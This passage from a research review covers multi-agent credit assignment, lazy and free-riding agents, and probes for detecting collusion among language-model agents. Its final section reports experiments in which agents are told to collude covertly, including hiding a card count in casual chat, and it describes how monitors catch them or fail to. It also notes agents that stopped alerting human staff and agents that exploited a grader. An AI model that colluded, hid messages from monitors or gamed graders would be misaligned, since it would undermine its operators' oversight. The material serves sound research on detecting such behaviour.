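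To check the credit itself, Moghaddasi then used the simulator to replay all 20 possible actions for each of 64 decisions to the end of the fire, with 16 sets of random draws. Four critics from teams that were still learning predicted the team's return well, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action, at earlier moments in the fire, it was 20 to 42 times too large, because noise in the 16-replay estimates had made the true credit look bigger than it was. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, the choice of action made no difference in any replay, yet the critic still credited some actions more than others.

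A critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong because credit is a small difference between large predictions. An R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is 30% of the returns' standard deviation. If a different action would change the return by only 3% of that standard deviation, the error is ten times the effect. The error would cancel if it were the same for every action, but training doesn't ensure this because the critic learns the result of only the action the agent took and has to extrapolate to the other 19.

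The size of the credit can't fully explain the poor results, since PPO rescales advantages within each batch. Whether the critic ranks the actions correctly matters more, but the replays were too noisy to determine this, even with 256 per action for one critic. FLARE shows that the credit is wrong and that it doesn't help, but the link between the two is still an inference.

### Rerunning a conversation

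Few environments can return to an earlier moment as FLARE can. Teams of language models that communicate only in writing are an exception, because a full transcript records everything each agent has read. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such transcripts to credit single messages with a method called C3. The current C3 replaces one message and actually runs the rest of the team, unlike the version in Zhang's survey.

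At a chosen point in the transcript, an agent writes several alternative messages. The other agents finish the task several times from each one. If every alternative gets the same number of reruns, the credit for message j is

Aⱼ = (average reward after message j) − (average reward after the other messages)

Suppose a "Reasoner" writes two plans for a mathematics problem and an "Actor" attempts the problem four times from each plan. If three attempts from the first plan and one from the second are correct, the first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The same eight attempts are also used to compute the Actor's credit, by comparing each attempt with the other three from the same plan. For the first plan, each correct attempt gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

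The method is exact apart from sampling noise, provided the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memory and the choice of who speaks. Chen and colleagues compared its ranking of four alternative plans with a ranking from 16 fresh reruns of each. Using four reruns per plan, the method reached a rank correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16 reruns. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and two or four times as much data did not close the gap. This result agrees with FLARE, although the critic here was a small language model trained on only 400 decision points.

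Chen and colleagues also used C3 to train the two-agent team. With each message limited to 512 tokens (fragments of words), the team solved 82.8% of the mathematics problems in MATH500, averaged over five runs. A team trained with a form of shared reward, which gave every message in a run the same score, solved 74.5%. A team trained with MAPPO solved 69.3%.

The lead was much smaller when messages could be up to 2,048 tokens long. With one trained team per method, C3 reached 89.5% and MAPPO 88.9%, but the team had already scored 88.5% before training. The same-score team reached 89.0% before its training collapsed, leaving it at 1.9%. Much of C3's advantage under the tight limit may therefore have come from teaching the agents to finish in less space. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, C3 still led MAPPO by 2.8 points. The collapse resembles the failure of the copies under shared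 reward in Ben-Gal and Tong's experiment, but one run isn't enough to establish that shared reward caused it.

### Where shared reward did as well or better

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) trains four language-model agents with separate weights to describe chest X-rays. Three agents cover the left, right and central regions, and the fourth combines their drafts into a report. The reward measures how well the report matches a radiologist's. In the main system, all four agents receive this same reward. In the alternative, the fourth agent writes a second report without one region's draft, and that region's agent earns the difference between the two reports' scores. The fourth agent keeps the shared reward.

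| Clinical measure | MIMIC-CXR, shared | MIMIC-CXR, counterfactual | IU X-ray, shared | IU X-ray, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 (findings and their relations) | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| CheXbert F1 (14 common findings) | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| GREEN (a language model's grade) | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.659 | 0.614 |

The counterfactual version also scored lower on all four measures of wording in both data sets. But all four measures were applied to the same pair of trained systems, with no estimate of how much scores would vary across repeated training runs. The result is better evidence that counterfactual credit brought no large gain than that it did harm.

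Baba and colleagues suggest that the fourth agent never works with a missing draft in normal use, so the second report partly reflects how well it copes with an unfamiliar input. If the regional agents work from the X-ray alone, as the design implies, this adds more noise than bias. The second report's score doesn't depend on what the removed agent wrote, so subtracting that score can't change which drafts earn more on average, apart from a rescaling for each X-ray.

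Subtraction can still make the signal noisier. If the two reports' scores have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a variance of

2v(1 − ρ)

This is less than v only if the correlation ρ is above 1/2. FLARE's shared random draws raise ρ above 0.99. When a language model writes a second report from a different set of drafts, ρ may stay below 1/2.

Chen and colleagues measured a related error in a three-agent mathematics team by replacing a message with an empty one, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does. At the 52 decision points where the message had the most influence, the reward without it differed from the average reward with a normal message by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences went in both directions, so they averaged only 0.02. Some of the 0.20 is sampling noise, but the figures suggest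 that removing the message shifts credit unpredictably from one point to the next. The shift is the same for every alternative message at a given point, so it matters most when a designer compares agents.

Zarov and colleagues' Avalon-M1, an organisation of up to nine language-model agents, is the largest demonstration that a team can learn without estimating each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, its average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training tasks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with improvements on 12. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier StarCraft experiments in which PPO agents trained on team reward alone matched methods designed for credit assignment. Their own experiments had no comparison team, so the results show that shared reward can be enough, but not that it is the better choice.

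### Noise, team size and redundancy

Avalon-M1 used very large batches to reduce noise. Each update drew on at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, and later as many as 900. In the sum game from the theory section, when nine agents share a reward, the noise in a single episode is 2.8 times the size of the learning signal. Averaging over 3,200 episodes, the size of Avalon-M1's smallest batch, reduces it to about 5% of the signal. Avalon-M1's noise must be larger than this, since its attempts lasted up to five hours and came from 147 different environments. Zarov and colleagues say that their method needed large batches and may not extend to hundreds of agents.

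Longer tasks make shared reward noisier, but they also increase the computation needed for exact counterfactuals. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation C3 needs grows with transcript length and the number of messages. In the short two-agent task, C3 needed 37% fewer tokens than MAPPO because each rerun starts partway through. Applying C3 to every message of a five-hour project would take far more computation.

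Chen and colleagues also found that credit became less reliable in most of the longer chains, even though the predicted noise in each credit doesn't depend on the number of agents. If n alternative messages share B reruns, this noise has a variance of σ²n²/(B(n − 1)), where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. The measured noise stayed within 10% of the prediction in teams of every size. To measure reliability, Chen and colleagues split the four reruns of each opening message into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the messages in the same order.

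| Team | Messages per task | Reliability | Variance of messages' true values | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Four roles, two in parallel | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Three agents | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

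Reliability falls mainly because the opening message matters less. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and nine others can make up for a poor restatement. On these figures, matching the two-agent team's reliability would take roughly 110 reruns of each message in each half of the test, instead of two. The teams differ in their agents' jobs as well as in their size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Credit was more reliable for two agents taking two turns each than for three agents taking one turn each, which suggests that the division of work matters more than the number of messages.

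When later agents can repair an earlier mistake, good early work is partly redundant and its true credit is close to zero. An exact method calculates this credit correctly but leaves the first agent with little to learn from. Counterfactual credit is more useful when the redundancy comes from agents duplicating each other's work. FLARE's eight agents can easily treat the same cells, and the difference reward gives them no credit for the duplication. The radiology agents have separate regions by design, so there is less duplication to remove.

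Changing one agent at a time can also miss what agents achieve together. Li and colleagues criticize COMA for treating agents as independent units, and propose Shapley credit partly for this reason. For example, if a fire goes out only when two agents spray it, an agent spraying alone gets no signal that a partner would have made its work useful. Moghaddasi describes an earlier method, D++, that addresses this by adding imaginary copies of the agent. *COSAC* (2026) includes a test based on XOR, the logical rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If a team receives a reward of 1 only when its two agents choose differently, and each chooses at random, then either choice earns 1/2 on average. A model that adds up separate contributions therefore gives both choices the same value, even though the reward depends entirely on how the two agents' choices combine.

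### What the agents did and what they represented

There is little evidence about how counterfactual credit affects roles. FLARE's evidence on behaviour comes mostly from the single fire described above, and the C3 experiments concern the value of messages, not the division of labour. The clearest results on roles come from teams with shared reward. In the radiology system, the left-region agent scored 0.214 on findings described as "left" and 0.011 on those described as "right", while the right-region agent scored 0.001 and 0.257 respectively. Shared reward evidently didn't blur these roles, but the designers had assigned them.

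Avalon-M1 fixed only the role of chief executive. During training, teams shifted toward using lead engineers, who worked differently from other specialists. Leads used production tools twice as often as other specialists and spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Specialists read the lead's record of work 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, as one might expect when every agent benefits from its teammates' progress.

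Cooperation didn't increase in every test. In one game, eight agents each chose between a safe reward and a riskier option that succeeded only if at least six of them chose it. The share choosing the riskier option fell from 98% to 56% over training. In a simulated cyberattack, agents still refused to take part, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted human staff fell from 77% to zero. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the alerts stopped because training never rewarded reports to outsiders. They had no team trained under another scheme for comparison, so they can't tell whether the shared reward was responsible.

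None of these results describes a network's internal representations. The closest is Moghaddasi's check of whether the COMA-style critics rank actions differently for different agents. The critics receive each agent's identity and type, but they ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The median rank correlation was 0.98 to 0.99, the same as for untrained critics. A probe might still recover an agent's type from the critic's activity, because the type is part of the input, even though the critic makes almost no use of it to rank actions.

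The prediction that a COMA critic should represent the most about the team assumes that the critic reaches the lowest possible error. But in FLARE, chance moves the return far more than one agent's action does, so a critic can ignore who is acting and still predict well. How much a critic learns about individual agents may therefore depend on how much those agents affect the return, as well as on the reward scheme.

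A direct test could use the trained networks Moghaddasi saved, which include eight teams with shared reward and eight with the difference reward, all with the same architecture and learning algorithm. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers another starting point. It implements COMA and several other methods in MAPPO, changing only the advantage calculation, and tests them on SMACv2. Pais and Higgins used the same StarCraft benchmark, so their role probe would carry over directly.

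Either test would have to exclude teams that failed to train. A FLARE actor that takes the same action regardless of the fire would have a D_act near zero, which a researcher could easily mistake for an effect of counterfactual credit on roles. The early Tribal Village results could have led to a similar mistake about shared reward.

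## Free-riding in trained teams

Some of FLARE's actors ended up repeating one action however the fire changed. Such an agent fits the usual description of a free-rider because it contributes almost nothing and still collects the team's reward, but it has stopped learning and gains nothing by being idle. Research on free-riding covers both agents that benefit from holding back and agents that never learned to help, and a remedy for one kind may not work for the other.

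### Two reasons not to contribute

Strategic free-riding arises when an agent's effort lowers only its own reward but the benefit is shared. Suppose contributing lowers an agent's reward by 3, perhaps through a penalty on computation, and adds 4 to the team's reward, which two agents split equally. The contributor gets back only 2, so it loses 1 by contributing, even though the two agents' combined reward rises by 1.

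| | Second contributes | Second holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 1 and 1 | −1 and 2 |
| First holds back | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

An agent earns 1 more by holding back, whatever its partner does. Better learning doesn't help, because two agents that each maximize their own reward will both hold back and earn 0, when each would earn 1 if neither held back.

Free-riding can also be a learning failure. In this case, effort carries no penalty and both agents receive the full team reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. For example, the first agent may already do the job well while the second is a beginner.

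| Second agent's choice | Team reward today | Team reward after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the job to its partner | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Join in | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both agents would be better off if the second one practised. But each early attempt lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, so training makes further attempts less likely. If the partner always succeeded and the second agent's attempts did no harm, the second agent's reward would be the same whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from.

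Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named this the "lazy agent" problem. They give the example of a two-player soccer team that earns reward for goals. When the weaker scorer shoots, the result is worse on average, so it learns to avoid shooting. In their own experiments, the problem appeared when one central learner controlled both players. Their remedy is to write the value of the team's actions as a sum:

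Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here h is what an agent has observed so far and a is its action. The team reward trains the sum of the agents' terms, and each agent then chooses its action using only its own term. Sunehag and colleagues also found shared weights useful, presumably because a weaker player then learns from the stronger one's experience.

Difference rewards solve the strategic problem in the first table. When holding back is the default action, an agent that contributes gets credit for the full 4 and nets 4 − 3 = 1, so contributing is the better choice. Difference rewards don't solve the learning problem in the second table, where a beginner that contributes earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Exact counterfactual credit removes the noise that teammates add, but it still depends on how well the agent currently performs.

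### Lazy agents in language-model teams

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding under shared reward as a recurring failure of language-model teams. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, treat it as strategic. Their agents work on a task in sequence, and each pays for the tokens it uses. To make effort worthwhile, they give agent i the reward

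Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + γcᵢ²/B + (ρ/n)C − (P if C < B)

where ℓᵢ is the agent's cost, cᵢ the quality of its output, C the quality of the final answer, B the threshold for success and n the number of agents. The designer sets the three weights: γ for good individual work, ρ for the shared result and P for the penalty when the team fails.

Liang and colleagues prove that with large enough weights, the game has only one equilibrium, and in it every agent contributes and the task succeeds. One condition is that ρ/n exceeds the highest marginal cost of quality. In the first table, this means raising each agent's share of a contribution from 2 to more than 3, which removes the dilemma. Part of the result is also assumed, because the proof gives every output a quality above zero, which rules out contributing nothing. The trained teams outperformed single models and other cooperative methods, but task scores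 alone can't show that free-riding had lowered the other teams' performance.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measures "cognitive loafing", in which a language model does less independent reasoning under peer pressure. The study uses no real message exchanges, in order to isolate the wording that triggers the effect. It therefore concerns conformity more than how a team divides its reward.

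The most detailed evidence of laziness comes from a team in which neither agent is penalized for its own effort. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an earlier system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. The two take turns on a mathematics problem, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer. Both agents are the same network with different prompts, so any laziness must come from the training, not from a conflict of interest.

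In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation in its first turn but overlooked the second E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent output a blank and then repeated the planner's answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness across many problems by blocking the network's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn. They computed the KL divergence between the network's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. A small divergence means the turn had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell toward zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, which is three fewer problems solved. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses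 narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%.

### The loss function and its repair

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training loss. ReMA uses a version of GRPO, a method that compares the reward for each attempt with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem. It divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, T, so that long attempts don't dominate:

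gₜ = Zₜ / T

Zₜ is turn t's contribution to the update before weighting. Suppose two attempts begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one. Unless Zₜ is at least twice as large in the longer attempt, training reinforces the shorter one more strongly. An agent that outputs blanks or copies its partner tends to keep attempts short. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with such behaviour had fewer turns.

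The argument works for right answers but not for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues write that a short wrong attempt receives a smaller penalty, but dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty larger. GRPO measures rewards relative to the group's average, so the larger reward for short right attempts and the larger penalty for short wrong ones cancel on average if short and long attempts at a problem succeed equally often. Dividing by T should therefore favour short attempts only if they succeed more often, so it may strengthen a tendency toward laziness without being its original cause.

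Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T and makes two other changes. It adds a bonus for influence, based on how much the probability of the next turn changes when the current turn is missing from the history:

Δ = log p(next turn without this one) − log p(next turn with it)

One attempt gives a noisy estimate, so Dr. MAMR averages Δ over turns with similar meanings from many attempts. The formula as printed has the wrong sign for its purpose, because a turn that makes the next one more likely has a negative Δ. Adding Δ to the reward would therefore favour turns that contribute little. The sign suits the other change, which lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns a bonus if discarding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

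The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5, measured in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

ReMA did worse than a single trained agent at every size, while Dr. MAMR did better. Dr. MAMR had extra supervised training to teach it to restart, but a version without restarts still beat ReMA on all four benchmarks in the comparison. Restoring the division by T lowered problems solved from 25 to 22 out of 40 on AMC23 and from 6 to 4 out of 30 on AIME24. Removing the influence bonus had a similar effect. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show which change made the reasoning agent less lazy.

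Under Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence rose during training. This is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the training rewards a closely related measure of influence. Influence also differs from usefulness, since a misleading step can greatly affect what follows, while a checker that correctly approves its partner's work may have almost no effect. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded each turn based on another model's grade, training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to agents exploiting the grader.

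### Crediting the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes two other remedies, CCPO and SEPO, for a team in which a Thinker writes its reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. In CCPO, the Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the joint result minus the solo result, so it is positive only when the team succeeds and the Solver alone fails. The Solver's reward mixes the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has helped in the past.

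The paper presents zero credit for a redundant Thinker as a way to discourage free-riding. But as in the radiology system, subtracting a score that doesn't depend on the agent's message leaves the agent's average update unchanged, apart from rescaling.

Subtracting the Solver's solo result from the team's result can also add noise. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and the team solves a problem 80% of the time but the Solver alone solves it 70% of the time, subtracting an independent solo result raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.37. The paper gives a condition under which CCPO has lower variance than a shared reward with no baseline, but GRPO already has a baseline because it compares attempts at the same problem.

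With GRPO, CCPO beat shared reward in 13 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH500, it was ahead for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. But on AMC23, the 7-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems with CCPO (18) than with shared reward (23). Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation.

SEPO assigns credit without the extra solo answers by having each agent rate its own work and its partner's. The ratings determine each agent's share of the credit. A correct final answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the agent with the larger share receives slightly more of the credit or the blame. This adjustment has a default weight of 0.2, so the final answer still determines most of the reward. If the team is usually right, an agent could gain by always rating itself highly. An optional step limits this by comparing an agent's share with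 its average over attempts at the same problem. SEPO beat shared reward in 6 of 15 comparisons, tied in 6 and did worse in 3.

The study also measured the Thinker's contribution directly, by removing it from trained teams and testing them on MATH500.

| Model | With Thinker | Without Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6% | 76.0% |

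The Thinker added 23 correct answers out of 500 for the smallest model, but only 7 and 8 for the other two, differences that could be due to chance. The scores with the Thinker match those of the CCPO teams, and the table has no equivalent scores for shared-reward teams, so it can't show that CCPO increased the Thinker's contribution. A fair comparison would also have to account for CCPO training the Solver to work alone. A Solver from a shared-reward team might do worse without the Thinker because it had never worked alone before.

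### The supplier who got no credit

Crediting only the agent that completes a step can stop its teammate from contributing, although lazy agents are usually blamed on shared reward. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two small networks to cook together in the video game Overcooked. In one kitchen, a counter separates a supplier, who has the ingredients, from a cook, who has the pot. The two agents split 20 points equally for each three-onion soup the team delivers. They also earn smaller rewards for intermediate steps. A language model designed some of these rewards but didn't control either agent.

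In the best reward program, putting an ingredient in the pot earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Urgun and Gungor then trained new teams in which the cook got all 6. Over five runs, the average score per episode fell by 67.7 points (95% interval 52.5 to 83.6) to 0.4, and the number of useful ingredients placed in the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1. Each placement still earned 6 points in total, so this test isolates the effect of who received them.

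Urgun and Gungor write that the supplier stops supplying once it gets no share of the credit. But the supplier still received half of every delivery reward, and supplying didn't reduce its own reward. It would have earned more by helping, so this looks like a learning failure rather than a strategic choice. Untrained agents rarely complete a delivery by chance, because both must take a long series of correct steps. Teams that earned reward only for deliveries also scored zero. The supplier's 1.5 points gave it something to learn from before the first delivery. The two chefs shared actor weights, but this evidently didn't prevent the failure when their jobs were so different.

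A second comparison used simpler, hand-designed rewards for intermediate steps. Sharing these rewards between the chefs instead of crediting whichever one acted raised the score by 65.2 points. But the supplier still helped under individual credit, despite the low score. In 150 test episodes with individual credit, the chefs delivered 407 soups, nearly all containing a single onion, and every onion had to come from the supplier. All the soups were worthless, but the team had learned to collect the bonus for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not anyone had ordered it. The test with the 6 points is therefore much better evidence that credit affects a teammate's contribution.

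Urgun and Gungor point out that these results apply only when the learning algorithm keeps each agent's reward separate. An algorithm that adds the rewards together would receive the same total under either division.

### Testing who contributes

An agent with low activity or a low score isn't necessarily free-riding, because a useful teammate may have both. There are three main ways to investigate further.

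| Method | What it needs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the agent and rerun the task | A task that can run again, and a choice of substitute | A backup that nobody needed, or one of several agents doing the same work |
| Measure its influence on teammates' policies | The teammates' action probabilities in each situation | Useful work that teammates can't see or don't respond to |
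| Read its internal activity | Access to the network and confirmed examples of free-riding | An agent that is idle because its partner has the job under control |

Removing an agent measures its effect on the team's result most directly, especially where replays can use the same random draws, as in FLARE. But this method can easily miss the value of a backup. If the main agent breaks down in one task out of 20 on average, and the backup saves the team each time, the backup's average contribution is only 0.05, and there is a 36% chance that 20 test runs will include no breakdown. Causing breakdowns deliberately would be a better test.

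Redundancy can also make hard-working agents look like free-riders. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.56 to 0.85 between language models that debate a question, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in studies of human groups. By a standard formula, n agents with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. At 0.56, five debaters are equivalent to 1.54 independent ones and four to 1.49, so removing any one of them has little effect even if all five work hard. The paper doesn't attribute the pattern to social loafing.

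Contribution also depends on who else is in the team, as Ben-Gal and Tong emphasize. When several agents can each do a job alone, like the two agents spraying the same fire, removing any one of them makes no difference, so each appears to contribute nothing. The Shapley value avoids this but needs many more runs. The measured contribution also depends on what replaces the removed agent, because if the removal confuses its teammates, even a free-rider will appear to contribute.

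Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence without using rewards or a critic. They apply the agents' actions one at a time in random order and record how each action changes the policies of teammates whose actions are still to come. An agent's score is the average of

Σⱼ [ H(teammate j's action before) − H(teammate j's action after) ]

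where H is entropy. Suppose an agent opens a door and its partner's probability of going through rises from 0.6 to 0.9, with only one alternative action. The partner's entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so the agent scores about 0.35.

In a foraging game where all the agents had to surround the same apple, actions that made teammates more certain of what to do also tended to raise the team's expected reward. But in a game of tag, predators that moved closer made their prey more certain of what to do but worsened its prospects. An agent that makes others more certain is therefore not always helping them.

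An agent can also score low without free-riding. In a simulated football game, Selmonaj and colleagues found that no player on a strong team had a noticeable average effect on the decisions or expected reward of the player with the ball. A detector with a simple threshold could have flagged the whole team as free-riders. The method also assumes that agents can see the full state of the game. If an agent does useful work out of sight, its teammates' policies may not change. A backup that never acts can score low too, because the score measures the effects of actions and not of being available.

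### What a probe would have to separate

One arXiv search found no study that detects free-riding from an agent's representations, and only two related papers. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) detects compromised language-model agents from the final layer's activity at the end of each response. It relies partly on related patterns that spread between agents through their messages. A free-rider may not spread such patterns, because it gives its teammates little to respond to.

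The other paper, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), is about collusion but raises a problem that would also affect probes for free-riding. The easiest way to produce examples of free-riding is to tell some agents to be idle, but a probe might then learn to recognize the instruction. The paper therefore also tests probes on agents that decided for themselves whether to collude. A study of free-riding would need the same test, using free-riding that emerged from training.

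It would also need a reliable way to label those examples. An agent may be idle because it is a backup, because it can't do the job, or because it is relying on others to do work it could usefully share. Two interventions would help distinguish these cases.

| Why the agent is idle | If its partner is removed | If it is made to work alongside its partner |
|---|---|---|
| It is a backup by design | It starts working | The team's result doesn't improve |
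| It is unable to do the job | It stays idle or fails | The result stays the same or gets worse |
| It relies on others | It starts working | The result improves |

Removing the partner doesn't distinguish a backup from a free-rider, because both start working. They differ in whether their extra effort would have helped while the partner was present. Lazy agents that never learned to contribute would seem incapable of it at first, and only further training would show that they could have learned.

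A probe would have to predict these labels from internal activity recorded before either intervention. It could look for an agent that stays idle even though its internal activity predicts a better team result if it worked. This sign is more specific than a representation of the partner's success, which wouldn't be enough because a good backup needs that information too. The probe might still miss a lazy agent whose network had never learned what its effort could achieve.

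The Overcooked kitchen would be a practical place to start. Giving the supplier no credit for placements already produces agents that fail to learn. Penalizing the supplier alone for each delivery across the counter could produce strategic free-riders, and adding a second supplier could produce backups. All the agents should receive the same kinds of observations, with no label for their role, and the probe should be tested on new teams from separate training runs. Otherwise it could score well by detecting the kitchen or the agent's position instead of why the agent is inactive.

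## Detecting collusion from internal activity

Collusion here means coordination among agents toward an end that their operator did not approve. Research on detecting it is further along than research on detecting free-riding. When experimenters tell some agents in a group to collude, probes can separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Much of this success comes from detecting the instruction to collude, and the probes do much worse when agents start colluding without being told to. None of these benchmarks varies the reward scheme, so they don't show whether it affects agents' internal activity in a way that a collusion probe could detect.

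### One score per agent, one score per group

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark in which groups of language-model agents do a task while some of them may be colluding. Its core is a set of 50 scenarios in which a committee of four chooses between two options, such as which of two hospital patients should receive a liver. Each scenario has a control run, in which all four agents have honest instructions, and a collusion run, in which two agents have secret instructions to push for one option and confer privately before the public discussion. In the hospital scenario, the two are told to favor one patient because the hospital's largest donor wants that patient to have priority. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages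 showed coordination.

To score individual agents, they recorded activity in the model's middle layers at the end of each public message. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents in the same runs. The regression's weights give a direction d in the space of activity, and agent i's score is

sᵢ = zᵢ · d

where zᵢ is the agent's activity after standardizing each unit. A high score means that the activity resembles a colluder's.

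A monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding, or whether any are, so it has to combine the scores into one for the group. With four scores ranked from s₍₁₎ (highest) to s₍₄₎, two simple rules are

Peak Suspicion = s₍₁₎

Deception Split = ½(s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎) − ½(s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)

If a committee's scores are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion is 2.0 and Deception Split is 1.8. If the scores are 3.0, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion rises to 3.0 but Deception Split falls to 1.7. Peak Suspicion is therefore suited to detecting one conspicuous colluder, and Deception Split to detecting two moderately suspicious ones.

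Rose and colleagues prove that both rules are likelihood-ratio tests if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Such a test compares how likely the scores are under the best-fitting pattern of collusion and under honesty. For Deception Split, S, the logarithm of the ratio is S²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score. With σ = 1, a split of 1.8 means the scores are about five times as likely under the best two-colluder explanation as under honesty. Honest committees also get ratios above 1, because the test always uses the pair whose scores look most like collusion, so the alarm threshold has to be set using honest runs. The independence assumption is also doubtful for agents that read one another's messages.

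Three other rules use more of the data. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier trained on four summaries of the scores, such as their range. Sorted Concatenation is a classifier trained on the activity of all four agents, ordered by score. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity between agents' activity. Rose and colleagues know of no single test that is best for every colluding group size and signal strength.

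### Results with instructed colluders

Rose and colleagues trained the detectors on the committees and then tested them, without retraining, on two other sets of tasks. One set covers six kinds of work, including code review and stock analysis. The other is a game of blackjack in which one agent counts cards and hides the count in casual table talk, while its partner uses the count to decide how much to bet. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five rules.

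| Model | Committees | Six other kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The abstract highlights the best rule for each model, which reaches 0.99 to 1.00 in blackjack. But an operator would have to choose a rule before seeing the results, and the best choice varies. Activation Alignment was the best rule for GPT-OSS in blackjack, but the worst for Qwen3 on the six other kinds of work. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even the best rule for Llama 3.1 caught only 38% of collusion runs in those six kinds of work. That estimate is rough because, with only 36 control runs, a 1% rate allows no false alarms.

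Probes have the clearest advantage over reading the transcript when colluders use a signal nobody anticipated. In blackjack, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of 20 collusion runs without a false alarm after seeing examples from the committees. With examples of covert card counting, it caught all 20.

However, every colluder in NARCBench has a secret instruction in its system prompt, the text that sets up an agent's role, and no honest agent does. Rose and colleagues left the instruction out of the final request, which was identical for all four committee members, but a language model's activity at the end of a message can depend on everything that came before it. A probe might therefore detect the instruction rather than collusion. As a check, they trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as expected. This doesn't rule out detection of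 the instruction, because neither half had one. The same observation confound arose with StarCraft units that could see their own type.

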